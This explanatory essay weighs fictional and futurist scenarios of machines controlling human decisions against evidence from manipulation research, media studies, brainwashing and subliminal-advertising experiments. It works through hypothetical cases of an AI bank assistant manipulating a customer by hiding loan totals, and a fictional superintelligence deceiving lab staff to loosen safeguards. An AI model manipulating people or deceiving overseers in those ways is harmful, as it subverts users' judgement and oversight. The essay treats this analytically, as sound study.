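# Machines that control human decisions: the scenarios of fiction and futurism, and what the evidence supports

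## What counts as manipulation, and how a speculative scenario can be tested

For more than a century, writers have imagined machines that control human decisions without needing force. People obey the machine because a signal has put them in a trance, because no one can answer its arguments, because they live in a false world it created, because they love it, or because life under its direction is so comfortable that they stop making decisions. The most extreme version is the "zombified" society, whose population still functions but has lost its will to the machine.

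Until recently, nobody could check any of this, because no machine could hold a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India to test whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change what people believed and did about public policy, money and health. Comparing such results with the stories takes care, partly because writers define "manipulation" differently and partly because the numbers are easy to misread.

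### One loan, four ways to sell it

Suppose a customer needs $5,000 to repair her car and asks her bank's AI assistant for a loan. The bank offers two. One runs for three years at 9% interest and costs about $159 a month. The other runs for five years at 14% and costs about $116 a month, but she would pay roughly $1,250 more in interest overall. The assistant recommends the five-year loan. The cases below differ only in how it makes that recommendation.

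If the assistant sets out both totals and points out that she has said she can spare only $130 a month, it is persuading her. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. She can redo the sums, or decide to cut her spending and take the cheaper loan.

Now suppose the assistant mentions only the monthly payments, never the totals, and keeps returning to what will happen to her job if she has no car. Every statement is true, but this is still manipulation, which means steering someone's beliefs or choices by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example of misleading with the truth, in which someone who wants to keep another person off a plane talks about recent crashes.

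Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both treat it as a special case of manipulation. An example would be the assistant telling her that the five-year loan is cheaper overall when its own figures show the opposite.

Coercion takes away her options but leaves her judgement intact. Suppose the bank can call in her overdraft at any time, and the assistant tells her this will happen tonight unless she signs. She fully understands her position, and she signs because she is thinking clearly. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Influence Campaigns* that both coercion and persuasion leave a person able to make an informed choice.

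Not everyone cuts the words this way. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or behaviour, and treat manipulation as a harmful kind of it. So does King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the same work. This is mostly a matter of labels, but it affects how to read the results. The study's measure of "persuasive efficacy" counts changes of belief or behaviour after the conversation, whether a good reason or a dirty trick produced them. So a large effect in an experiment on AI persuasion is not yet evidence of manipulation. (Counting the tricks doesn't settle it either. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.)

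There is a deeper disagreement about what the kinds of manipulation have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each covers some cases but not others. One influential version of the first holds that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits the missing totals but not nagging or guilt trips, which the victim notices. Trickery accounts also have trouble with nagging, which need not fool anyone. Pressure accounts cover nagging but not the missing totals.

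Carroll and colleagues lean towards the hidden-influence view and offer a test. Influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't assent. Manipulation probably requires that the person not know. The test is handy but seems wrong about nagging. A customer whom the assistant pesters six times a day still has all her options, and few people would call that coercion. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to unite the cases by saying that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery leads people to faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, thinks no strict definition will ever cover every case. For judging scenarios about machines, "getting round their judgement" seems precise enough, because it covers both hidden influence and wearing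 people down.

The encyclopedia entry distinguishes ordinary manipulation from global manipulation. Ordinary manipulation, such as flattery, guilt trips and missing totals, influences a particular decision. Global manipulation, which philosophers discuss in debates about free will, reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, by brain engineering, brainwashing or magic. A zombified society would need something close to global manipulation. Experiments with chatbots measure ordinary manipulation, so evidence that a machine can influence a decision is not evidence that anything can reprogram a person.

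### Does anyone have to mean it?

Real software could steer people without anyone having planned it, whereas controlling machines in fiction tend to have a plan. For example, the bank's system might test thousands of wordings and keep those that get the most signatures. After a few weeks, it might no longer mention totals, even though no programmer asked for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a very similar algorithm and lists the possible verdicts. One is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. A third is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The fourth is that influence is manipulative when the system or its designer lacks care about how it works.

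The main reason to require intent is to exclude accidents. A system that is still trying actions at random might do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it, and Carroll and colleagues think it too lax to call that manipulation. They propose that a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense requires neither feelings nor consciousness, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure it.

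Even between humans, requiring intent can seem too strict. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it, and that she may not even be aware of this aim. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, drops the requirement for machines. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of this.

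European law mostly judges manipulation by its effects rather than by intent. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI techniques, and the wording that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes covers systems with "the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's draft guidelines do not require that any human meant to deceive, even though the quoted sentence also refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They do require that significant harm be reasonably likely, so much everyday manipulation falls outside the ban.

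Leaving intent out seems right for judging scenarios as well. The customer who never sees the totals ends up with the worse loan whether or not anything intended that result. Without a test of intent, a scenario also can't be dismissed simply because machines don't want anything.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

To test influence, researchers typically assign people at random to two groups, let one talk to the AI, and then compare the groups. The effect size is the average change the AI caused, and researchers report it in two units.

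Percentage points count shares of people. If 40% of the comparison group would take the five-year loan, and 44% of those who talked to the assistant would, the effect is 4 percentage points. (It is also a 10% relative increase, which sounds more impressive, so it pays to check which of the two a headline means.)

Many studies instead ask people to place their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, as Akbulut and colleagues did. If the comparison group averages 50 and the other group 54, researchers sometimes call this difference 4 percentage points too, but it doesn't mean that four people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone may have moved by four points, or one person in ten may have moved by forty while the rest didn't move.

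The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 20 points, a shift of 4 points is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers were closer together, with a standard deviation of 8, the same shift would be 0.5. Measuring shifts in standard deviations allows comparison between studies that use different scales.

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 puts the average person in the AI group above about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two groups still overlap almost completely. If people sign whenever their score is above 50, and the average score starts at 50, this shift raises the share who sign from 50% to 58%. If the average starts at 30, the same shift raises the share from about 16% to 21%. A small average shift therefore changes the most decisions where opinion is already evenly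 split.

What the comparison group did also matters. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, that group read information cards that favoured one side, so the effects measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading. This is a harder test than comparing a conversation with no intervention at all.

### What a story can and cannot show

The standard argument against treating stories as evidence comes from *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He had noticed that people kept responding to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Part of his complaint is that storytellers choose events for their drama. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, though that may be much likelier than a heroic victory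 over robot warriors.

The more serious problem is that a story cannot contain probabilities. An author can't write "I don't know" where the plot needs a weapon or a door, so a story combines dozens of definite guesses, and a short title makes them feel like one idea. For a broadcast to hypnotise a city, for example, such a signal must exist, work through ordinary screens, work on nearly everyone, go unnoticed, and be able to carry detailed orders. Even if each of these five conditions had a generous 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have a 1 in 32 chance.

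Yudkowsky also objects to using the film as a starting point. Most of the work in thinking about the future is picking out which possibilities deserve attention. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of candidates. If singling out one scenario takes 100 bits, four candidates remain after 98. Someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has narrowed the field that far without the evidence to justify it. People who do this treat the film more like a historical case from a planet similar to ours, though they don't believe it is a prophecy.

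Another weakness of stories about mind control is that the author writes both the persuader and the people being persuaded. A speech in a novel is irresistible because the novelist has the listeners give in.

What stories do provide is evidence about the people who write and read them. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

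| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the AI turns against us |

Control links the two columns. The machine that runs everything for its comfortable owners belongs in the second row, and the machine that people love more than each other belongs in the third. Dihal has explained in a lecture that the hopes turn into fears so readily because the qualities a machine would need to fulfil them would also let it choose not to. These hopes and fears don't show how likely any of the scenarios is. Cave and Dihal say that such perceptions may be quite detached from the real technology but can still influence how people develop and regulate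 it.

Dismissing a danger because it sounds like science fiction is just as easy a mistake, since a plot is not evidence for or against a risk. E. M. Forster described something very like video calls in a 1909 story, and they later became real. Yudkowsky's rule that an issue has to be "argued in its own right" applies to dismissing a risk as well as to asserting one. Writers also often draw on things they have observed. Hyland (2026), in *Black Mirror and Narratives of Technological Malaise*, quotes Charlie Brooker, the creator of *Black Mirror*, on why the series seems to predict events, "I'm just exaggerating something I've seen." The thing seen may be worth investigating even if the exaggeration isn't. Hyland also reports the view that such stories work as thought experiments, which is what some questions need, because no survey will settle whether a population that is content, and directed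 by a machine, has lost anything.

### Six questions

To test a scenario, then, one has to take it out of its story and ask about the parts.

1. By what mechanism does it work? A trance, an argument, a false picture of the world and an emotional attachment are separate claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.
2. How large is the effect per exposure?
3. How many people does it reach? Reach is the share of a population that actually receives the attempt. An assistant installed on every phone reaches only the people who open it.
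4. How long does it last? Persistence is what remains of the change after weeks or months. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues were already asking about this in 1953, as *Artificial Influence* recalls, because people can appear convinced and then carry on as before.
5. Does it push everyone the same way? If ten banks' assistants each push their own bank's loan, they may sway a great many customers and leave the market about where it was.
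6. What opposes it? This includes rival persuaders, friends, journalists, courts and plain stubbornness.

The answers to the middle questions can be multiplied to estimate the total effect. If a machine with the earlier effect of 4 percentage points reaches a tenth of an electorate of ten million, and half the effect survives until voting day, the result is 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, or 20,000 votes. If an equally good machine reaches as many similar people for the other side, the two effects roughly cancel out. Twenty thousand votes can decide a close election, but that is very far from control over how people vote. Even if the machine reached everyone and the effect didn't fade, 4 points would be 400,000 votes out of ten million.

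The arithmetic is crude, because a single experiment can't show whether contact every day for years would add up to much more than one conversation or whether people would get used to it. An effect found in one setting also may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries and between subjects, with people hardest to influence on health, and King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The arithmetic doesn't apply at all to scenarios in which people have handed the decision itself to a machine, because there is no belief left to shift. The relevant questions are then how people came to hand it over and whether they can still take it back.

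## The picture of a "zombified" society and the claims it contains

These questions are hard to apply to the picture of a zombified society, because "zombie" has meant several things and people who use the word about AI tend to mean most of them at once. Knowing where each meaning came from makes them easier to separate.

### The mill and the horde

The zombie comes from Haiti. Early European writers on the colony mostly used the word for a ghost. Haitian folklore also had the figure of a dead person with no will, whom a sorcerer raises to work for him. Hoermann (2017), in *Figures of terror*, argues that American writers and film-makers turned this figure into a horror character during the US occupation of Haiti (1915–1934), when the occupiers ran a brutal system of forced labour.

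William Seabrook's travel book *The Magic Island* (1929) did much to spread the idea of the zombie. A Haitian named Constant Polynice told Seabrook about a headman who, in 1918, put nine dead men and women to work in the fields of the Haitian American Sugar Company. In the story, the zombies eat salt, realise they are dead and rush back to their graves. Seabrook was appalled to find zombies working for a modern business. Hoermann thinks Seabrook missed the point, and that Polynice was telling him a parable about how the company treated the living.

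The film *White Zombie* (1932) took up the sugar theme. Its villain, played by Bela Lugosi, runs a mill with zombie labour. The Conversation's *Pride, prejudice and the mutation of zombies from Caribbean slaves to flesh-eaters* singles out a scene in which the workers just turn the machinery "around, and around, and around", and the viewer can't tell whether they are zombies or slaves. This calm, productive workforce serving somebody else's purpose is probably the closest precursor of the zombified society. The condition isn't permanent, though, since the heroine wakes up when the master who enslaved her dies.

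Hoermann objects to equating zombies with slaves. Enslaved people kept their consciousness and their will. That is why overseers needed whips, and why enslaved people could resist, in small ways every day and finally in the revolution that freed Haiti.

Unlike earlier zombies, the dead in George Romero's *Night of the Living Dead* (1968) have no master. They eat the living, and their victims rise and join them. The film calls them ghouls, and the word "zombie" came later from fans and critics. JSTOR Daily's *Colonialism Birthed the Zombie Movie* describes Romero's zombie as a metaphor for contagious disease and consumerism. Romero made the condition contagious, and salt no longer cured it. People who describe a society zombified by AI usually combine the controller from the sugar-mill stories with the contagion from Romero's film, although none of these stories has both.

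### The philosopher's zombie

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experience, so no observation of behaviour could settle whether someone is one. David Chalmers made the idea famous in the 1990s. Such creatures might write books and prove theorems, as Steven Hales puts it in P2P Foundation's *Philosophical Zombies*, but "inside they are empty and dark". They would show every sign of having a will, haggling over wages and perhaps leading a slave revolt, whereas a worker in Lugosi's mill might feel everything and be unable to stop. The worry that AI will drain people's inner lives is therefore separate from the worry that it will make their decisions.

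Marušič and Sergaš (2023), in *The Basilisk and the Zombie*, try to connect the two. They describe the zombie as an automated, swarming creature that lacks rational will but keeps its appetites. They also borrow a scale of consciousness from the writer James de Llis, who thinks much of the world's population has slid below ordinary consciousness, partly because of things like TikTok. De Llis believes nobody could tell such people from anyone else. Marušič and Sergaš disagree, and expect the decline to show up as weak self-control and a strong urge to consume.

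That makes the idea testable, but it also changes the subject. Psychologists can measure short attention and strong appetites, but neither is an absence of experience. Marušič and Sergaš also count the humans in *The Matrix* as zombies, although those people make decisions all day long and just don't know where they really are.

### Brainwashing

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced "brainwashing" to English-speaking readers in 1950, in a newspaper article about Communist China. He later described a brainwashed person as a living puppet or human robot whose condition was not visible from outside. The idea became frightening during the Korean War, when captured American airmen confessed to waging germ warfare and 21 American prisoners refused to go home. The CIA began searching for ways to control minds, under the name MKUltra. But the 21 were a tiny share of the several thousand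 American prisoners who survived, and most of the 21 eventually went back.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through what the Chinese authorities called thought reform, and published the results in 1961. In the prisons, interrogators kept prisoners short of sleep and often in chains. Cellmates who had already confessed denounced newcomers for hours on end. Confessing brought better treatment, then demands for a fuller confession. Nearly everyone confessed to something, and some came to half-believe it. After their release, most of the Westerners gradually shed the views their captors had pressed on them, and only a few remained converts. Lifton complained that people imagined brainwashing as an irresistible, almost magical technique.

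His sample has a weakness, since he met the Chinese subjects after they had left for Hong Kong, and a thoroughly convinced person might well have stayed. Even so, the interviews are evidence against the idea that a person can be turned into a robot. The captors completely controlled a person's surroundings for months or years, yet in most of the Westerners the effect faded once that control ended.

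### The needle and the television set

People had a milder version of the same fear about newspapers and radio. In the "hypodermic needle" model, a broadcast works like an injection that affects everybody in much the same way. Wartime propaganda had made this seem plausible, although some historians of the field suspect that few researchers ever believed anything so crude and that later scholars made the idea starker in order to refute it.

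The best-known evidence against the idea that media inject opinions directly into people comes from Erie County, Ohio, where Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed about 600 voters repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign. By their count, the campaign converted 8% of voters from one side to the other and reinforced the existing choice of 53%. Many people also got their political news from friends who followed it more closely, a pattern that became known as the two-step flow.

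Voters in Erie County were hearing two campaigns at once, so the study can't show what a single unopposed one would have achieved. Later research also found that news coverage has a good deal of influence over which issues people consider important. And unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer back and might take over some of the role of the well-informed friend. Still, the study does undermine the assumption that a message reaching everyone affects everyone alike.

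The image of the trance returned with television. Marie Winn's *The Plug-In Drug* (1977) collected parents' accounts of children who sat glassy-eyed in front of the set. But when the psychologist Daniel Anderson and his colleagues observed preschoolers watching television, they found that the children looked at the screen and away again about 150 times an hour. The children also paid less attention when the researchers played the dialogue of *Sesame Street* backwards, so they had been following the programme even if they looked vacant.

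### The word reaches AI

The spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti warned about thinking machines in the early 1980s. According to Big Think's *Mechanized minds*, he expected them to surpass human intelligence within ten or fifteen years and reduce people to "a society of idle zombies" (the article's summary, not his own words). Machines now do much of what he listed, from translation to composing music, though this happened later than he expected. But he presented his forecast about people as a choice. They could give in to endless entertainment or exercise their minds, an option the workers in the mill don't have.

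*A[I] Zombie Apocalypse Is Already Upon Us*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, first blames smartphones and recommendation algorithms for loneliness and distrust. Its author, a marketer of more than twenty years, expects AI that imitates people to make both worse and predicts that humans will "fade into the background" and dwindle away. The post doesn't describe anyone losing their will to a machine, and the word "zombie" appears only in the title. One commenter complained that the post had no data and predicted that an AI had written or heavily edited it. Another pointed out that AI learned to write from humans, so plenty of humans presumably write like that too. The author replied that they had written the text themselves, apart from some suggestions by the writing tool Grammarly.

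Others describe a more active controller. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a concern that AI systems could "reliably override human judgment and values" and turn people into passive consumers of culture. Rezgar Akrawi, a leftist researcher writing for ZNetwork, describes "voluntary digital slavery", in which people have an illusion of choice while algorithms direct their decisions in the interests of capital without their noticing.

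The most ambitious term is "persuasive singularity", which Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, defines as the point at which AI becomes so good at influencing people that "resistance becomes nearly impossible for the average person". Vernor Vinge imagines a technology with much the same effect in his novel *Rainbows End*. Gesnot credits the idea to "some researchers" and cites Ienca (2023), who in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* describes the problem more mildly, as unprecedented capabilities for targeting and influencing people. As signs that the point may be near, Gesnot lists brain-computer interfaces, devices that surround people all day, and better deepfakes. These are trends in access and realism, and none of them measures how well people resist influence, which is what the definition is about.

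### Five separate claims

Together, these uses of the word contain five claims: loss of will, unawareness, uniformity, contagion and irreversibility. Each could be true while the other four are false, and different observations would count against each.

Loss of will means that people carry out the machine's aims even where these conflict with their own, and could not refuse if they tried. Obedience alone is weak evidence for this. A driver may follow every satnav instruction because she wants to get to her sister's house. A better test is whether she keeps following the instructions when they lead somewhere she doesn't want to go. If she turns round, she hasn't lost her will. Loss of will can also occur without any of the other four. A gambling addict may know exactly what the slot machine is doing to him, be the only person who plays it, infect nobody, and recover a year later.

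Unawareness means that people don't know something is steering them. Someone who books a hotel from a list, without knowing that the hotels at the top paid to be there, still has her will but is wrong about the list. Researchers can test for unawareness by telling a random half of the customers how the list works. If customers already knew, the claim that they were unaware fails. If they didn't know but book the same hotels after being told, they were unaware, but the secrecy didn't affect their choice. Akrawi's version of the claim requires the secrecy to affect choices, because he says that people believe they are choosing.

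Uniformity means that people become more alike. *Artificial Influence* warns that if machines hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs may become "highly correlated" with theirs. There is already some evidence of convergence in writing. Gesnot cites a 2024 study in which stories written with AI help resembled each other more than those written without it, and a 2025 study in which Indian writers using a Western model's suggestions drifted towards Western style. In both cases, the writers were presumably pursuing their own aims with a tool that tends to offer everyone similar words.

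The spread of opinion measures uniformity, and it can change independently of the average. Suppose people's views on a policy average 50 on a scale of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If AI moves everyone up by 4 points, the average becomes 54 but views vary as much as before. If the average stays at 50 while the standard deviation falls to 10, views have become much more alike. A stable or growing spread among heavy users, compared with similar people who use AI less, would count against uniformity. It would not rule out control, because telling each person something different might be an easier way to make people obey. Gesnot worries about both homogenised thought and polarisation, which require separate evidence, although both can happen at once if people grow more alike within two camps that move apart.

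Contagion means that affected people pass the condition on to people who never used the machine. Suppose 1,000 users pick up a belief from a chatbot. If each person who holds it passes it to an average of 0.5 others, the successive groups number 1,000, 500, 250 and so on, and the spread dies out at a total of about 2,000 people. If each passes it to an average of 1.5 others, it keeps growing until it starts to run out of new people. Researchers could test for contagion by giving some people access to a chatbot at random and then questioning their friends. If the friends' views don't change, the claim fails. A thousand people who form the same belief after talking to the same chatbot share a source, but they haven't infected each other. Delusions linked to chatbots, for example, can develop in private conversations. Removing the chatbot would prevent new cases that come directly from it, but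 wouldn't stop a belief that was already spreading from person to person. Contagion also doesn't require anyone to lose their will, since people pass on gossip knowingly and with pleasure.

Irreversibility means that taking the machine away would not return people to how they were before. The natural test is to remove it for a month or a year and see how far they recover. Most of Lifton's Western prisoners recovered from far harsher conditions, and salt was enough to restore the zombies in Polynice's story. But a change can also be hard to reverse when everyone's will is intact. A city that tears up its tramlines after an open debate and a fair vote can't easily bring trams back. Dependence on AI could become permanent in the same way, through lost skills and closed offices. Irreversibility is therefore the claim that depends least on the other four, and evidence that people are hard to hypnotise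 does not refute it.

### What the image gets right, and whom it insults

The picture does capture something that "persuasion" and "manipulation" leave out. Both words describe somebody changing a mind, which doesn't quite fit a man who picks up his phone to check one message and puts it down at midnight, having made no decision he can remember. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection of expert predictions, Rosalie Day, who co-founded a clinical-research platform, expects most people to meet AI's growing role with "a despondent shrug". Adam Clayton Powell III says in the same collection that digital life had already made people less willing to get their facts from reliable sources. These are opinions, but the behaviour they describe is familiar, and "zombie" is a vivid name for it. The behaviour also comes and goes, and the man with the phone may spend the next morning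 arguing with his landlord.

The objection that the word is insulting has a historical basis. Haitians carried out the only successful slave revolution in the Atlantic world, and a little over a century later American books and films showed them as bodies without minds. Hoermann calls this a symbolic re-enslavement that took away "even" their consciousness. The Haitian author René Depestre used the image against the colonisers, calling colonisation itself a process of "general zombification". Recent writers mostly apply it to the general public. The philosopher Nick Land, whom Marušič and Sergaš quote, wrote of voters in democracies that the arc of history "bends towards zombie apocalypse". People who make such claims rarely include themselves. Believing the claim also gives them an excuse to ignore what the supposed zombies want and decide on their behalf, which is rather close to the loss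 of control that the scenario warns against.

People described as "zombified" also have no obvious way to rebut the claim. Akrawi's user might say that she chose her phone and likes it, but someone under an illusion of choice would say the same. Marušič and Sergaš decided against a questionnaire because self-reports are unreliable, and instead studied films and novels, which seem an even worse guide to what ordinary people want.

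Distrust of self-reports does have a basis. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The study showed that people can be sincerely wrong about why they chose something, because identical stockings ruled out the shoppers' own explanations. If the choices had been spread evenly across the table, the researchers would have had to drop the idea that position influenced them. The LessWrong commenter who thought an AI had written the post had no such comparison, and the author could only reply "I wrote it", which is itself a self-report.

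## Signals and messages that bypass the will

The position of the stockings influenced the shoppers' choices without their noticing. Writers have imagined sights and sounds with a much stronger influence, which bypass a person's judgement and make them obey or collapse. Such an input would be a cognitive exploit, hijacking human thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program.

The buffer overflow, a common software exploit, shows how much must be true for the comparison to hold. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 20 letters, and an attacker types 200 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra characters spill into neighbouring memory, where the program stores the location of the next instruction to run. Random characters there will usually crash the program, but carefully chosen ones can make it run the attacker's instructions. Crashing the program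 is much easier than controlling it, and control is possible only because the computer keeps data and instructions in the same memory in the same form.

### The air loom

The earliest detailed description of a mind-controlling machine came from a psychiatric patient. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, published a book about James Tilly Matthews, a tea merchant who believed that a gang hidden near London Wall was controlling him with a machine called the "air loom", which sent out magnetised gases. Matthews said the gang could lift an idea into his brain, where it floated for hours, and he called this "kiteing". He thought similar gangs were controlling government ministers. Haslam wrote the book partly to justify keeping Matthews in hospital, because two doctors had declared him sane.

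In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described the "influencing machine" as a recurring delusion in schizophrenia. Patients told him about boxes with cranks, wires and batteries that put thoughts into their heads, took thoughts out, or moved their limbs. One patient, a former philosophy student called Natalija A., believed that a rejected suitor was operating a machine shaped like her body, and that she felt whatever he did to it. Tausk thought such patients had lost the sense of where they ended and the world began.

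These patients believed that the brain could receive finished thoughts from outside. The experience was real to them, but they explained it with the science and technology of their time. Matthews described gases and magnetism, which were exciting science in the 1790s, and Tausk's patients described electrical equipment. Since the symptom stayed the same while the machines changed, the cause was probably in the patients. They also felt painfully that they were being controlled, whereas members of a zombified society are supposed not to notice.

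### Pictures that stop the brain

Stories about deadly information are old. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Basilisks* lists an 1889 tale by Ambrose Bierce about a story that kills its readers, and A. E. van Vogt's "nerve lines", simple patterns that plant hypnotic commands in anyone who looks at them. David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988) explains the idea in terms of computing. Its terrorists stencil walls with a pattern that kills people who see it, and wear distorting goggles themselves.

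Langford described the origin of this idea in Ansible's *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* He had been reading about the flaws of pattern-recognition software, and about Gödel's theorem in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He combined the two and thought of an image that the brain's recognition system cannot represent, so that trying to process it crashes the brain. A teacher in a later Langford story, published in Lightspeed, says the inventor had looked for problems that crash the brain and then made one "you can't ignore".

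"BLIT" therefore assumes that vision has an input it can't handle, that a failure there stops the rest of the brain, and that everyone has the same flaw. Gödel's theorem offers less support for this than it seems to. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, but these statements don't stop the system from proving others. Hofstadter illustrates the theorem with a record that shatters the record player it is played on, but in his story each new player needs a new record.

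Brains also cope well with pictures that don't make sense. People who look at a Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing with two possible orientations, see it flip from one to the other without harm. Other brain functions can also continue when vision fails. Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person blind, but they keep breathing because the brainstem controls that. Langford says his ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility" and hopes that such images are impossible.

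In Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), a hacker looks at an image resembling television static and his mind crashes. The image works only on hackers, because years of handling binary code have built pathways for it in their brains. Other people are vulnerable to spoken syllables related to ancient Sumerian, which reach a layer beneath ordinary language and act as commands. Stephenson assumes that brains share a low-level instruction code, as computers of one type share a machine code. Nobody has found such a code, although people do share a capacity for language, and scholars today read Sumerian tablets without feeling compelled to act. The rule about hackers is more realistic, because an exploit that depends on what someone has learned won't work on everyone.

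Vernor Vinge moved further from the magic signal with each book. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a superintelligence hidden in an ancient archive takes over people's minds, but a character guesses that it began with ordinary deception. It could have distorted the information on the laboratory's network, made cautious staff look incompetent, and invented emergencies so that the others would build more with fewer safeguards. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the rulers infect people with a virus, then use medical scanners to adjust it until each victim cares only about an assigned job. The "You-Gotta-Believe-Me" technology in *Rainbows End* (2006) also works in two stages, with a mild infection that prepares the brain and then an advertisement, shown during a football match, that makes the infected want nougat.

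Chemistry can change what a person wants, as it does in Vinge's later novels. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease cause compulsive gambling or shopping in a minority of patients. But the doctor can't choose what a patient will crave, or give the patient a particular belief. Chemical control also requires getting something into people's bodies, so a screen alone would not be enough.

### Popcorn and iced tea

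On 12 September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had influenced cinema audiences with messages they couldn't see. He said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" every five seconds for six weeks that summer, during screenings of the film *Picnic* in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Each flash lasted 3 milliseconds according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, or a third of a millisecond according to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*. The podcast Skeptoid puts the claimed audience at 45,699. Vicary said that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

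Britain, Australia and the main association of American broadcasters banned the technique, while researchers tried to reproduce the result and failed. According to Discover's *Whatever Happened to Subliminal Advertising*, Vicary admitted in a 1962 interview that his data were "too small to be meaningful" and called the experiment "a gimmick". Some later accounts say he made the numbers up. He never published the study in a journal, and he had no comparison group, so even real figures could have been due to a hot week or to showing people a film about a picnic.

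In a controlled study in 1991, Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues gave 237 people music cassettes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and secretly swapped half the labels. After five weeks of daily listening, neither memory nor self-confidence had improved, but the listeners tended to report whichever improvement the label promised.

Some newer experiments did find effects. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006) flashed the words "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, for 23 milliseconds at a time while volunteers did a computer task. Afterwards the volunteers chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In one version, the researchers first gave half of them salt drops to make them thirsty:

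| | Chose Lipton Ice after hidden flashes | Chose it without them |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | more than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | about half | 20% |

There are reasons to be careful with these enormous effects. They come from small laboratory studies, and other teams have failed to reproduce several famous results of this general type (unnoticed cues that change behaviour). Stroebe's account in Scientific American says that only thirsty people respond, but in these figures people who weren't thirsty responded too. A 2011 follow-up found the effect only in thirsty people who liked the brand but didn't drink it regularly.

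Even if the numbers are right, the volunteers chose between two drinks moments after the flashes, and they were free to want either. When the researchers flashed the same words during two film clips, people watching a funny scene from *Madagascar* chose the tea more often, and people watching a grim scene from *Trainspotting* chose it less often. People would presumably have obeyed a command during either scene. The flashes seem to bring a brand to mind, much as a smell can bring an activity to mind. In a 2005 experiment with 56 students, 36% of those in a room that smelled faintly of cleaning fluid listed cleaning among their plans, against 11% in an unscented room. If the groups were equal in size, that is ten students against three. The researchers did not check whether any of the students went on to clean.

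### Flicker

Flashing light can bypass judgement by triggering seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, roughly one person in 4,000. The flicker makes large numbers of nerve cells in the visual cortex fire together, and in susceptible people the synchronised firing spreads. On 16 December 1997, a *Pokémon* episode on Japanese television showed several seconds of red and blue flashes at about 12 per second. Ambulances took 685 viewers, mostly children, to hospital, though many had symptoms milder than a seizure.

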